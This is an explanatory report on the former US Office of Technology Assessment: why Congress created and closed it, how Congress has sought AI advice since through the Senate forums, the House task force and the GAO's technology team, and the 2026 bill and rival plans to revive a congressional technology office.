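# Calls to revive the Office of Technology Assessment for AI oversight

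## What was the Office of Technology Assessment, and why did Congress close it?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an agency of the US Congress that studied the likely effects of new technologies on behalf of congressional committees. Congress created it in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Its main product was the technology assessment, a study that set out a technology's likely benefits, harms and costs, and the policies Congress could adopt, without recommending one. Some people now want the office back to advise Congress on artificial intelligence, and much of that argument depends on how the old office worked and why it closed.

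### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s federal spending on science was growing fast, and most of the experts who could judge it worked for the president. NASA's budget rose from $500 million to $1.9 billion in two years, according to an advocacy group's fact sheet, CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*. George Miller, the California Democrat who chaired the House science committee, complained in 1963 that members had to take a great deal on faith. That August, Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska said committees were getting their expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money once Congress approved it. Both complaints appear in a 1995 history of the office by Gregory Kunkle, then a doctoral student, in *The OTA Legacy*, the CD-ROM archive that the office's staff assembled as it closed.

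The idea of technology assessment came from Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee. He wanted Congress to match the White House in expertise and to have early warning of technology's side effects, chiefly on the environment. He introduced a bill in 1970. Some industry leaders saw it as disguised regulation, and critics joked about "technology arrestment". Supporters responded by talking less about early warning and more about independent information, and Kunkle argues that the appeal to independent information got the bill passed. In the House debate, Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected that the president would have too much say over the proposed governing board, and he persuaded the House to fill it with members of Congress instead. The House then passed the bill by 256 to 118. Democrats voted heavily in favor, and Republicans split 76 to 79.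 President Nixon signed it on October 13, 1972.

Opponents had asked why Congress could not give the job to an agency it already had. The General Accounting Office, renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, audits federal programs and tells Congress how well they work. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers members' questions and writes background reports, mostly from existing knowledge. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican who backed the bill, replied that the GAO examined programs after the fact and that the Library's researchers lacked the right kind of expertise for the work. Congress had the same dispute again in 1995.

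### What the 1972 Act set up

The Technology Assessment Act put the office under a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, with the OTA's director as a nonvoting member. The Board hired the director for a six-year term. It also appointed ten outside members to an advisory council, where they served alongside the heads of the GAO and the CRS. The Act required executive agencies to provide information on request and barred the office from running its own laboratories.

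A committee chair could request a study, either independently or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The Board could also request one, as could the director after consulting the Board. Ordinary members of Congress could not request studies themselves.

The office began work in early 1974. Board members placed their own aides on its staff, and conservatives accused the Board's first chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, of using the office for his own ends. The second director, Russell Peterson, won control over hiring but then drew up his own list of topics to study. The committee chairs on the Board saw the list as competition for their requests, and Peterson left after about a year. His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, ran the office from 1979 until 1993 and kept its work close to what committees asked for. Daddario's early-warning system made little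 progress.

### How a study worked

A study usually started with conversations between OTA staff and committee staff. The committee chair then sent a formal request, most often jointly with the senior member from the other party. OTA staff checked whether they had the resources, whether they could add anything useful, and whether interest in the topic was broad and bipartisan. The director then took a proposal to the Board, which decided whether to go ahead.

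Next the office recruited an advisory panel of technical experts and people with a stake in the outcome, choosing them for their differences. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticize drafts, but its members did not have to agree. Peter Blair, an assistant director, said in a 1994 talk in the Office of Technology Assessment's archive that Congress probably would not have asked for the study if a consensus had been possible. A team of permanent staff, temporary recruits and contractors did the research and held workshops. Outside reviewers, sometimes as many as a hundred, then read the draft. After the director approved the final text, the Board voted on whether to release it.

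With that vote, the Board certified that the staff had followed the procedure, without endorsing the contents. Blair recalled a Board member who voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day put out a press release attacking some of its policy options.

The finished report gave Congress a set of options and the probable consequences of each. The office left out recommendations by habit, although the 1972 Act does not forbid them and lets the Board make them by majority vote. In the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Blair said that the first assessment did contain recommendations and that the office came to regard this as a mistake. Some of the office's supporters disagreed, including George Brown, a California Democrat on the Board, who said in 1988 that the OTA should at least be free to name the best option.

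By Blair's figures, a full assessment took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, excluding overheads. The Associated Press reported in 1988 that the text typically ran to 300 pages or more. The office issued nearly 750 publications over its lifetime, including background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to a peak of $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995 (about $33 million in 2019 dollars), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 from fiscal year 1985 onward. The highest staff number in federal budget documents is 210, for fiscal year 1993, but it may include contractors.

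One of the shorter studies illustrates the OTA's method. On February 3, 1983, the House Committee on Government Operations asked the OTA to review the scientific evidence on polygraph (lie detector) tests. The committee's chairman was Jack Brooks, who had rewritten the Board's membership in 1972, and the senior minority member, Frank Horton, joined the request. That March, the Reagan administration moved to test many more employees with access to secrets. The advisory panel included the president of a polygraph firm, a union official, and two psychologists, David Lykken and David Raskin, whose experiments were part of the evidence under review. People at the National Security Agency, the FBI and a civil liberties group gave advice or commented on drafts.

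The office published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* in November 1983, nine months after the request. The staff found some evidence that polygraphs help in investigating a specific crime, but across the 24 studies that met minimum standards, the share of guilty people whom examiners correctly identified ranged from about 35 to 100 percent. They found only four studies on screening employees, all with serious flaws, and concluded that the research did not establish the test's validity for that use.

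The staff also showed that when leakers are rare, even a very good test would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is leaking secrets and that the polygraph is right 99 percent of the time. Testing everyone will probably catch the leaker, but it will also flag about 10 of the 999 innocent employees, so roughly ten of every eleven people who fail will be innocent. The staff left out privacy, ethics and whether agencies found the tests useful, because the committee had asked only about validity.

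### The missile defense paper

The office's most disputed publication, a background paper on missile defense technology, did not go through the full procedure. In March 1983 President Reagan called for research toward a defense that would remove the threat of nuclear missiles, which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". The OTA hired Ashton Carter, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later secretary of defense, to write the paper, and he had full access to classified studies.

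Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, focused on weapons meant to destroy Soviet missiles in their boost phase, the few minutes when the engines burn. One problem was that the Soviet Union could shorten this phase. The American MX missile took three minutes to burn out, but studies for the Defense Department showed that a missile of about the same size with a quarter less payload could burn out in less than one. It would still be inside the atmosphere, where some beam weapons cannot reach. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defense was too remote a prospect to guide public expectations or national policy.

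Pentagon officials called the paper technically flawed and asked the OTA to withdraw it, but the OTA refused. Gibbons had three analysts review the paper, and they told him to stand by it. Later that year, *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that these reviewers had been unsympathetic to missile defense from the start. It also accused the office of political bias and of disclosing sensitive information. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to look into the OTA's operations. Kunkle writes that the disclosure charge did not hold up.

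The Board had ordered a full assessment in March 1984, before the paper came out. The office delivered it in 1985 and followed it with the more technical *SDI* (1988). In 1988, Peter Sharfman, an OTA manager, told the Associated Press that even the Pentagon's missile defense organization would now accept Carter's main findings. As an OTA manager, Sharfman was not a neutral judge. Senator Jesse Helms was still calling the OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

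### Why Congress closed the office

In November 1994 Republicans won control of the House for the first time in 40 years, after promising in their Contract with America to cut Congress's committees and staff. Their leaders soon announced that they would eliminate the OTA.

The OTA came close to surviving. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican and former head of Corning Glass, persuaded the House to move a smaller OTA into the Library of Congress, with about $15 million a year instead of $22 million. The Librarian of Congress, James Billington, feared for his own budget and lobbied the Senate against the plan. The Senate Appropriations Committee voted 13 to 11 to close the office. A conference of the two chambers then tied on whether to restore it, and under the rules a tie meant that the attempt failed. This account comes from M. Granger Morgan, a Carnegie Mellon professor who was furious about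 the result and blamed absent supporters as well as opponents. The OTA closed on September 29, 1995.

Officially, Congress closed the OTA because its work duplicated that of other agencies. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, praised the OTA's professionals but said the GAO and the CRS could do the same work. Later writers have mostly looked for other motives.

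In *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, Graves and Schuman (2020) argue that symbolic budget cutting was by far the most important reason Congress closed the OTA. On their account, Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, wanted to abolish a congressional agency so that Republicans would have the moral authority to make deeper cuts in the executive branch. They considered the OTA, which received less than 1 percent of Congress's budget, the most vulnerable agency. Their best evidence is from an April 1995 appropriations hearing, where a representative of the Heritage Foundation, which had sharply attacked the office in 1984, testified that the OTA did good and useful work but argued for abolishing it anyway.

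One explanation for the closure is Republican distrust, which people link to the missile defense papers. Graves and Schuman consider that distrust, and a wider belief that the staff leaned left, real but secondary causes. Adam Keiper, writing in *The New Atlantis* in 2004, gave the suspicion of bias more weight, though he was explaining why Republicans opposed bringing the office back. Gingrich described the OTA as a bureaucracy of mostly liberal Democrats that gave bad advice. Blair, who worked there throughout the dispute, told Statecraft that he does not think the missile papers were the main cause. The behavior of some senior Republicans supports his view. Ted Stevens of Alaska had complained in 1988 that the office was wasting its time as a focal point for dissidents, yet he spoke with regret when the Senate voted to close it. Charles Grassley of Iowa, who sat on the Board, defended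 it in the same debate as one of the few truly neutral sources Congress had.

Blair puts more weight on how few members used the office. Its clients were committee leaders and their staff. About a third of the members were new in 1995, and the newcomers did not know what the OTA was. Gibbons agreed, telling the *New York Times* that September, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Only 31 members of Congress ever served on the Board. The rule that reserved requests for committee chairs had kept the workload manageable, but it also left the office with few supporters. Slow reports also hurt the office. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House science committee, complained that they came out after Congress had already written the laws they might have influenced.

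The budget explanation and the one about users fit together well. The first explains why Republican leaders wanted to abolish something, and the second explains why they chose the OTA and met little resistance. The missile defense explanation looks like the weakest of the three, since eleven years had passed and the Republicans who knew the office best often defended it. But the committee vote was 13 to 11 and the conference vote was a tie, so even an old grudge could have changed the result.

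### The law that stayed in force

Congress stopped funding the OTA but left the 1972 Act in place. It could do this because it funds an agency in two steps. An authorization is a law that creates an office, sets its duties and permits spending on it. An appropriation is a separate law, normally passed every year, that provides the money. The 1972 Act authorized up to $5 million for the office's first two years and "such sums as may be necessary" after that, with no end date. For fiscal year 1996, Congress appropriated $3.6 million to shut the office down, and it has appropriated nothing for the office's operation since. The section that created the office, *Office of Technology Assessment*, was still in the 2020 edition of the U.S. Code.

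Congress could therefore restart the OTA with a line in a spending bill. The House tried this in 2019, but the final act dropped the money. Blair thinks restarting the office would be easier than building the same function inside another agency. Congressional leaders would have to appoint a new Board, which would then choose a director and an advisory council. Funding alone would bring back the office on its 1972 terms, and Congress would have to amend the Act to give ordinary members the right to request assessments.

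## How has Congress informed itself about AI without the OTA?

After 1995, members of Congress who wanted technical advice turned to the GAO, the CRS, their own staff and outside experts. Many staffers found this inadequate well before AI became pressing. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff in which 81 percent said that access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise was "very important", but only 24 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Senate and the House each set up a temporary bipartisan group, while a permanent team at the GAO took on more AI work.

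### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI and promised a series of "Insight Forums". He hosted them with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, reasoned that AI did not fall within any single committee's jurisdiction. They held three briefings for senators that summer, one of them classified, then nine forums between September 13 and December 6. After an opening session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as health care and finance, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, extreme risks, and national security.

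The senators learned about AI by moderating debates among invited guests. The working group counted more than 150 experts from companies, universities, unions and advocacy groups. The senators closed the discussions to the press and the public but later published the guests' written statements.

Critics objected to the closed sessions and the guest list. The first session featured Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk, and many people dismissed it as a photo opportunity. Later sessions had more varied guests, but the balance depended on the topic. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 13 people from labor unions among the 127 who attended the first seven forums. The national security forum had 21 guests, including the heads of Palantir and Anduril, which sell AI systems to the military, but only three from civil liberties groups or unions. Most of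 the industry guests asked for more government funding, and the group spent little time on the risks of providing it.

Mike Capps, who runs the AI company Howso and attended the seventh forum, defended keeping the meetings private. He told Lazzaro (2023, *2023's most pleasant surprise*) that the senators asked well-informed questions, that nobody was performing for television, and that about 80 congressional staffers were taking notes. Privacy may well have improved the conversation, but it also made it harder for outsiders to check what the companies told the senators.

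The eighth forum, on extreme risks, showed the limits of the format. Schumer asked the 17 guests to give, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Some said zero, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. Russell had also taken a public position, signing a petition that March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. OTA staff would then have examined the evidence behind each position, but the forums had no such stage. Apart from the hosts, only two senators attended any part of that session, and five attended part of the one on national security.

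Neither Zach Graves nor Matthew Biggs asked for the OTA back in his written statement, though both might have been expected to. Graves, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on why Congress closed the office, attended the seventh forum as head of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. *Statement of Zachary Graves* is mostly about copyright. Near the end, he asked Congress to hire more committee staff, give the CRS and the GAO more money, and make it easier to commission work from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. He mentioned the OTA only in connection with the GAO's efforts to take over its mission. Biggs, the president of a union of engineers and other technical workers, spoke at the national security forum. *Statement of Matthew Biggs* does not mention the OTA. He argued that the government permanently loses technical skill when it hands core technical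 work to contractors, but he was talking about the Defense Department.

The working group published a 31-page roadmap on May 15, 2024, eight months after the first forum. The senators called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defense, endorsed several existing bills and left most of the lawmaking to committees. They also supported "further federal study of AI", including by federally funded research centers, and wanted the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, to report on the laws and regulations that affect AI innovation. They did not propose reviving the OTA to do this work.

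IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap. Most advocacy groups disliked it, according to reactions collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House adviser, complained that many forum guests had stressed research on AI's effects on society, yet the senators proposed narrow technical research. The roadmap and the written statements are still available, but the forums created no staff to update them.

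### The House AI Task Force

In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a House task force on AI with 24 representatives, 12 from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsored the 2026 bill to revive the OTA, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Members took evidence from companies, researchers and the public, and their staff also met GAO experts to discuss AI in health care.

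The task force published its report on December 17, 2024, after about ten months. The report had 15 chapters, 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to a passage from it quoted in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) summarizes the chapters, which range from national security to farming. The task force's members expected generative AI to change most jobs rather than replace them. They did not find enough reason to restrict "open" models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can run them.

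The task force left some of the hardest disputes undecided. Its members largely declined to recommend copyright legislation while courts were still hearing the main cases. They also did not decide whether federal law should override state AI laws, but they described several ways Congress could do this and recommended that it commission a study.

The task force generally advised proceeding step by step and relying on the regulators that already oversee each industry. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, thought this suited a technology that changes quickly and has many uses. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that it would let preventable harm happen first. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the approach but complained that the task force had avoided the question of state laws.

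This approach requires regulators who understand AI. The task force recommended that agencies hire more experts, and at the launch Obernolte said regulators were already doing the job and needed tools and resources from Congress. That same week, Congress was preparing a stopgap budget that would keep key technology agencies short of money, as Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) pointed out. None of the 15 chapters in the task force's report was devoted to Congress's own need for technical advice.

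The task force's work ended when it delivered the report, although its members described the report as a first step. The people who did the work kept some of the knowledge, and in June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a nearly 270-page draft for regulating the most advanced AI models. But Congress loses this kind of expertise when the members who have it leave.

### The GAO's technology team

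The GAO has the closest thing to a permanent replacement for the OTA. It began doing technology assessments in 2002, and in January 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team. The team grew from 49 people that year to 166 by the end of fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). That was above the OTA's old cap on permanent staff, but the comparison overstates the GAO's capacity for technology assessment, because STAA staff also audit federal science programs. Between 2019 and early 2025, the team published 67 audits and 32 technology assessments.

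The assessments are similar to the OTA's. In one on natural disasters, the STAA found that machine learning was making forecasts of storms, floods and wildfires faster and better. But gaps in the data could make forecasts less accurate in rural areas, and some people did not trust the results. The staff set out five policy options for dealing with these problems. By early 2025 the team had published eight assessments on AI, including two on generative AI in 2024. It added another in 2025 on generative AI's effects on people and the environment. Unlike the OTA, which mostly waited for a committee to ask, the GAO often starts technology assessments itself so that it can serve several committees at once.

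The STAA also produces two-page summaries, called Spotlights, typically in about three months. In a September 2024 Spotlight on generative AI in health care, the staff reported that companies were developing tools to design drugs, improve medical imaging and reduce paperwork, but that most of the tools were largely untested in real settings. About 70 drugs developed with some help from generative AI were in clinical trials at the end of 2023, and none had reached the market. In another Spotlight, on deepfakes, the staff warned that detection tools had limited success in real-world conditions and that exposing a fake may not stop it from spreading.

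GAO's fastest help is informal. In 2023 and 2024, its experts advised committees and members on AI more than 67 times. They spent six months commenting on several important AI bills for one committee before it considered them, and sometimes replied within 24 hours. That speed addresses the old complaint that the OTA was too slow. But staff who reply within a day must rely largely on what they already know, so the quick advice depends on the slower research.

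In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on management, found four gaps in the scientific help available to Congress, the largest in spotting new technologies early. The academy considered a new agency but recommended strengthening the existing ones and adding an advisory office. By 2025 the GAO, assessing its own work, considered the gaps substantially closed. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the STAA "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the OTA.

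The team's future also depends on the GAO's budget. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a cut of $396.5 million, or 49 percent. Gene Dodaro, then the head of the GAO, warned that the agency would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress. According to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025), an article for an advocacy group that wants the OTA back, about 2,200 employees could have lost their jobs, and GAO officials said technology assessment might end altogether.

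Congress nearly lost its main technology advisers in a dispute that had little to do with technology. Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the committee, said he wanted to curtail the GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat on the committee, said the real reason was that the GAO had repeatedly found the White House illegally withholding money that Congress had approved.

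The cut did not become law. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), testimony by the GAO's acting head, reports that Congress gave the agency $811.9 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as the year before. Because costs kept rising, the flat budget meant fewer staff. The GAO requested 5.9 percent more for fiscal year 2027, which would still leave its workforce about 10 percent smaller than at the end of fiscal year 2024. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the pending spending bill would provide an increase of nearly 6 percent.

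The CRS was Congress's other in-house source of advice, but it has no team dedicated to technology assessment, so Duffany doubted that it could take over if the STAA closed. The House committee's 2025 plan would also have cut the CRS by 10 percent.

### Fellows and company briefings

Congress also relies on outside groups for expertise. The TechCongress fellowship places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places people with technology expertise in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career conservative staff in AI policy and helps run a network for more senior policymakers, with trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who directs the foundation's AI policy work, said staffers often come to him because their boss wants to "do something on AI" and has given no other direction.

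Fellows can give an office knowledge it could not otherwise afford, because AI companies pay far more than Congress does. Critics worry that too many of the programs have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships do good, especially when fellows stay in government, but has asked why Congress relies on private money for experts it could hire itself.

Companies also brief members and staff directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The figures for Google and Meta cover many subjects besides AI, and none of the totals shows how much was spent on explaining the technology. Company staff often know the most about it, but they have a stake in what Congress decides. Hammond gave the example of Nvidia, whose experts understand chips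 very well and whose revenue depends on export rules.

### Was the problem a lack of advice?

Supporters of a new office point out that the Senate forums and the House task force have ended, fellows usually move on, and companies have their own interests. Kosar told Transformer that legislators need a broker who can help them understand "what they're not being told".

The 2025 budget fight gave supporters another argument. Duffany argued that Congress should not keep its technology advisers inside an agency that might lose its funding for other reasons. A separate office would be safe from disputes over the GAO's audits, but it would still need funding from Congress every year, as the OTA did.

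The main reply is that Congress had plenty of advice about AI and did not act on it. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group that favors strong regulation, called the Insight Forums a "stalling tactic". They said that Congress already had "mountains of evidence" and that the forums had diverted the momentum for regulation into a process dominated by industry. They wanted binding rules, so they had reason to consider the evidence sufficient, but the House report supports part of their case. It followed ten months of work on AI and still recommended another study of state laws. Kosar himself says that Congress could expand its support agencies at any time but does not seem to want to.

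Both sides can find support in the record because the disputes were of different kinds. At the eighth forum, the guests disagreed about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and nobody working for the senators was assigned to test the guests' claims. An office like the OTA could have done that, even if it could not have settled the question. The disputes over copyright and state laws are partly about whose interests should prevail. An assessment could show Congress the drawbacks of each choice, but members would still have to agree on one.

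## Who wants to revive the office, and what would it do?

On October 29, 2026, five days before the midterm elections, five representatives introduced H.R. 10946, a bill to reopen the OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. The lead sponsor was Mark Takano, a California Democrat. His cosponsors were three Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sean Casten and Bill Foster of Illinois, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House AI Task Force. The office would advise Congress but would not regulate AI companies, and none of the rival designs would regulate them either. Congress would have to pass a separate law to do so, such as the draft on advanced AI models that Obernolte released with Lori Trahan in June.

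### What the bill would change

The proposal would add a two-week deadline for the office to answer questions, as Will reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (2026). The office would also report on science and technology trends of national importance, and it could take on scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. Its staff would coordinate with the GAO and the CRS to avoid repeating their work. Longer studies would continue, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group that keeps the old office's archive online, in its statement *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

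Takano and his allies have introduced similar bills since 2019. The 2023 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), or H.R. 5055, shows how they would rewrite the 1972 Act, although the 2026 bill may differ on some points.

The 2023 bill would have let any member of Congress request an assessment. The Technology Assessment Board would review each request, and the office would then decide whether to do the work, giving priority to the issues the Board considered most important. As far as practicable, the office would also carry out as many assessments for one party's members as for the other's. That rule would guard against favoritism, but if one party made far fewer requests, the office might have to turn away good requests from the other party or miss its target.

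Staff would also have had more freedom to help informally, by briefing members and commenting on draft bills without the Board's review, as long as they relied on existing research and their own expertise. Once a year, the Board would have held a meeting where members could propose topics, and it would have sent the appropriators a count of the requests received and the work done, so they would know how many members were using the office when they set its budget.

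| | 1972 Act | Proposed redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Governing board | Six senators and six representatives, half from each party | The same (2023 bill) |
| Who appoints the board | The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate | Leaders of both parties in each chamber, jointly (2023 bill) |
| Who may request an assessment | Committee chairs, the Board and the director | Any member or committee, the Board and the director (2023 bill) |
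| Speed | No deadline | Answers to questions within two weeks (2026 bill) |
| Publication | The office may publish its findings | The office must publish the findings of completed studies (2023 bill) |
| Experts on leave from other employers | No specific provision | Up to one year (2026 bill) |
| GAO and CRS | Their heads sit on the advisory council | The office must also coordinate its research with theirs (both bills) |
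| Money | Up to $5 million for the first two years, then "such sums as may be necessary" | No sum named (2026 bill) |

The bill does not name a sum, but even if it did, the office would need a separate appropriation before it could hire anyone.

### Earlier bills and the $6 million requests

Members have introduced bills to restore the office in nearly every Congress since 2001, by CSRL's count. Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, led many of the early attempts in the House. During the 2007–2008 Congress, Senator Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, supported giving the office $25 million a year. Takano introduced his first bill to rename and redesign the office in 2019.

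| Year | House bill | House sponsors | Senate sponsors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | H.R. 4426 | 51 Democrats, 1 Republican | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Did not pass |
| 2022 | H.R. 6573 | 32 Democrats | None | Died in committee |
| 2023 | H.R. 5055 | 12 Democrats | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Did not advance |
| 2026 | H.R. 10946 | 4 Democrats, 1 Republican | None reported by November 2 | Introduced October 29 |

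The shrinking list of House sponsors overstates the decline in support, because the 2026 bill was only a few days old and members often sign on later. Republican support has always been thin. The only House Republican sponsor in 2019 was Elise Stefanik of New York, and the Senate Republican sponsor both times was Thom Tillis of North Carolina. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reports that Tillis's staff said he would not sponsor the bill again in the current Congress. He later announced he was leaving the Senate. Obernolte is the first House Republican to sponsor the redesign since Stefanik, and he knows more about AI policy than most members of either party.

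Supporters have also tried to restart the office through the annual spending bills. In May 2019, House Democrats proposed $6 million for it (Cahlink, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, 2019). The House Appropriations Committee approved the money by voice vote, but it was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. In *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano* (2024), Takano asked for the same amount for fiscal year 2025. As a fallback, he wanted a new outside study of Congress's scientific advice, including whether to write the GAO's technology team into law. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats and no Republicans requested $6 million for fiscal year 2026. Ted Lieu, a former co-chair of the AI task force, was among them. Neither request reopened the office.

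### What changes in January

H.R. 10946 will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it first. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so they will chair the House Administration Committee, where the 2022 and 2023 bills stalled, and write the first drafts of the spending bills.

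The new majority could also fund the office under the 1972 Act without passing the bill, as Liberal Currents' *Congress Needs Its Tech Experts Back* suggests, but the old limits on requests would still apply. The first regular budget it writes will be for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027, unless the current year's spending bill is delayed into the new Congress.

A Democratic majority would not guarantee the office's revival. Democrats controlled both chambers in 2022, when Takano's bill died in committee. That was before ChatGPT, and AI has become a much bigger political issue since. But only 34 Democrats, about one in six of the party's representatives, signed the 2025 letter, which suggests that most had other priorities. President Trump would also have to sign either a new law or a spending bill.

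### Why supporters want it

The sponsors have different hopes for the office. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), a press release from U.S. Representative Don Beyer, Casten asked how many promising technologies Congress had failed to fund while it backed dead ends. Obernolte wants laws that deal with complex problems without holding back innovation more than necessary. An office that lays out options could serve both purposes, which helps explain how the bill attracted sponsors who might disagree about regulating AI.

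The Federation of American Scientists is concerned with how Congress judges the many AI bills before it. In the federation's *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn says that lobbyists for AI companies are offering members draft bills of their own. One would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Kohn thinks members need independent help assessing the risks and benefits of every such proposal, whoever wrote it. For this bill, for example, an assessment office could examine which dangers would fall below the threshold and whether anyone can estimate such risks before a model's release.

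The federation's Erica Goldman adds that members of both parties would have a reason to trust the office's answers, because they would govern it together. But she writes in *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that the old office took most of a decade to earn that trust. Congress may have to vote on the current AI bills long before a new office has earned it.

Max Moran of the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinizes the executive branch, wants a counterweight to industry. His *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That is about 357 lobbyists for 535 members, two and a half times the OTA's cap of 143 permanent staff. The comparison is rough, since many of those lobbyists work on taxes or antitrust law and the OTA's staff covered everything from acid rain to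 missiles. An assessment office could check what companies tell members about their technology, but it could not match the companies' political influence.

The plan to recruit experts on leave is also hard to reconcile with Moran's argument. Some of those experts would come from companies and could expect to return to them within a year. They would bring current knowledge of AI that Congress cannot easily hire for, but also the same conflict of interest that critics see in privately funded fellowships. The 2023 bill left the rules for such appointments to the Board, which would have to decide, for instance, whether an engineer from an AI company could work on a study of AI regulation.

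Liberal Currents wants a broader job for the office. It argues that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used the government's own technical systems against it, and that congressional committees need technical help with oversight and regulation. Staff would investigate how agencies use technology as well as assess new inventions. Such investigations are closer to the GAO's traditional work and could bring the office into more direct conflict with a president.

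Grant Tudor has made the case for several years. In *The Congressional Futures Office*, Tudor and Warner (2019) argued that Congress was losing its capacity to absorb technical knowledge just as science and technology were becoming more complex. If they are right, Congress needs people who can interpret reports and apply them to legislation, and more reports alone will not be enough. In *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, Tudor (2026) presents a revived OTA as a way for Congress to make sense of AI.

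Some of the earliest recent arguments for a revival came from the right. Kevin Kosar and Zach Graves called for recreating the OTA in a 2018 R Street paper that discussed online piracy, encryption and self-driving vehicles. Kosar's reasoning has little to do with AI in particular. He told Transformer that civil servants develop much of the policy in a parliamentary system, but Congress has to write its own laws, and its members come from all kinds of backgrounds, so he wants professional staff to support them. He expects such an office to attract people who know much more about AI than the average legislator, but not people at the cutting edge of the field.

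### Rival designs

The GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany that the agency's own team could meet "almost any congressional [science and technology] need". One of the rival plans would build on that team instead of reopening the OTA.

In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, was looking for sponsors for its draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would make the GAO's STAA team a permanent office in law. The GAO could hire AI specialists for it outside the usual civil service rules and appoint fellows for up to two years. The bill would authorize $13.4 million a year for the STAA for ten years. The commission describes this as an appropriation in its fact sheet, but the draft only authorizes the money.

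Any member of Congress could ask the STAA for studies, data or briefings on legislation. The STAA would have to fully analyze a technology's benefits and risks only when the president or an agency has sent Congress an assessment or recommendation and a member or committee wants help evaluating it. The STAA would have no bipartisan board, and the head of the GAO would appoint its director after consulting committees.

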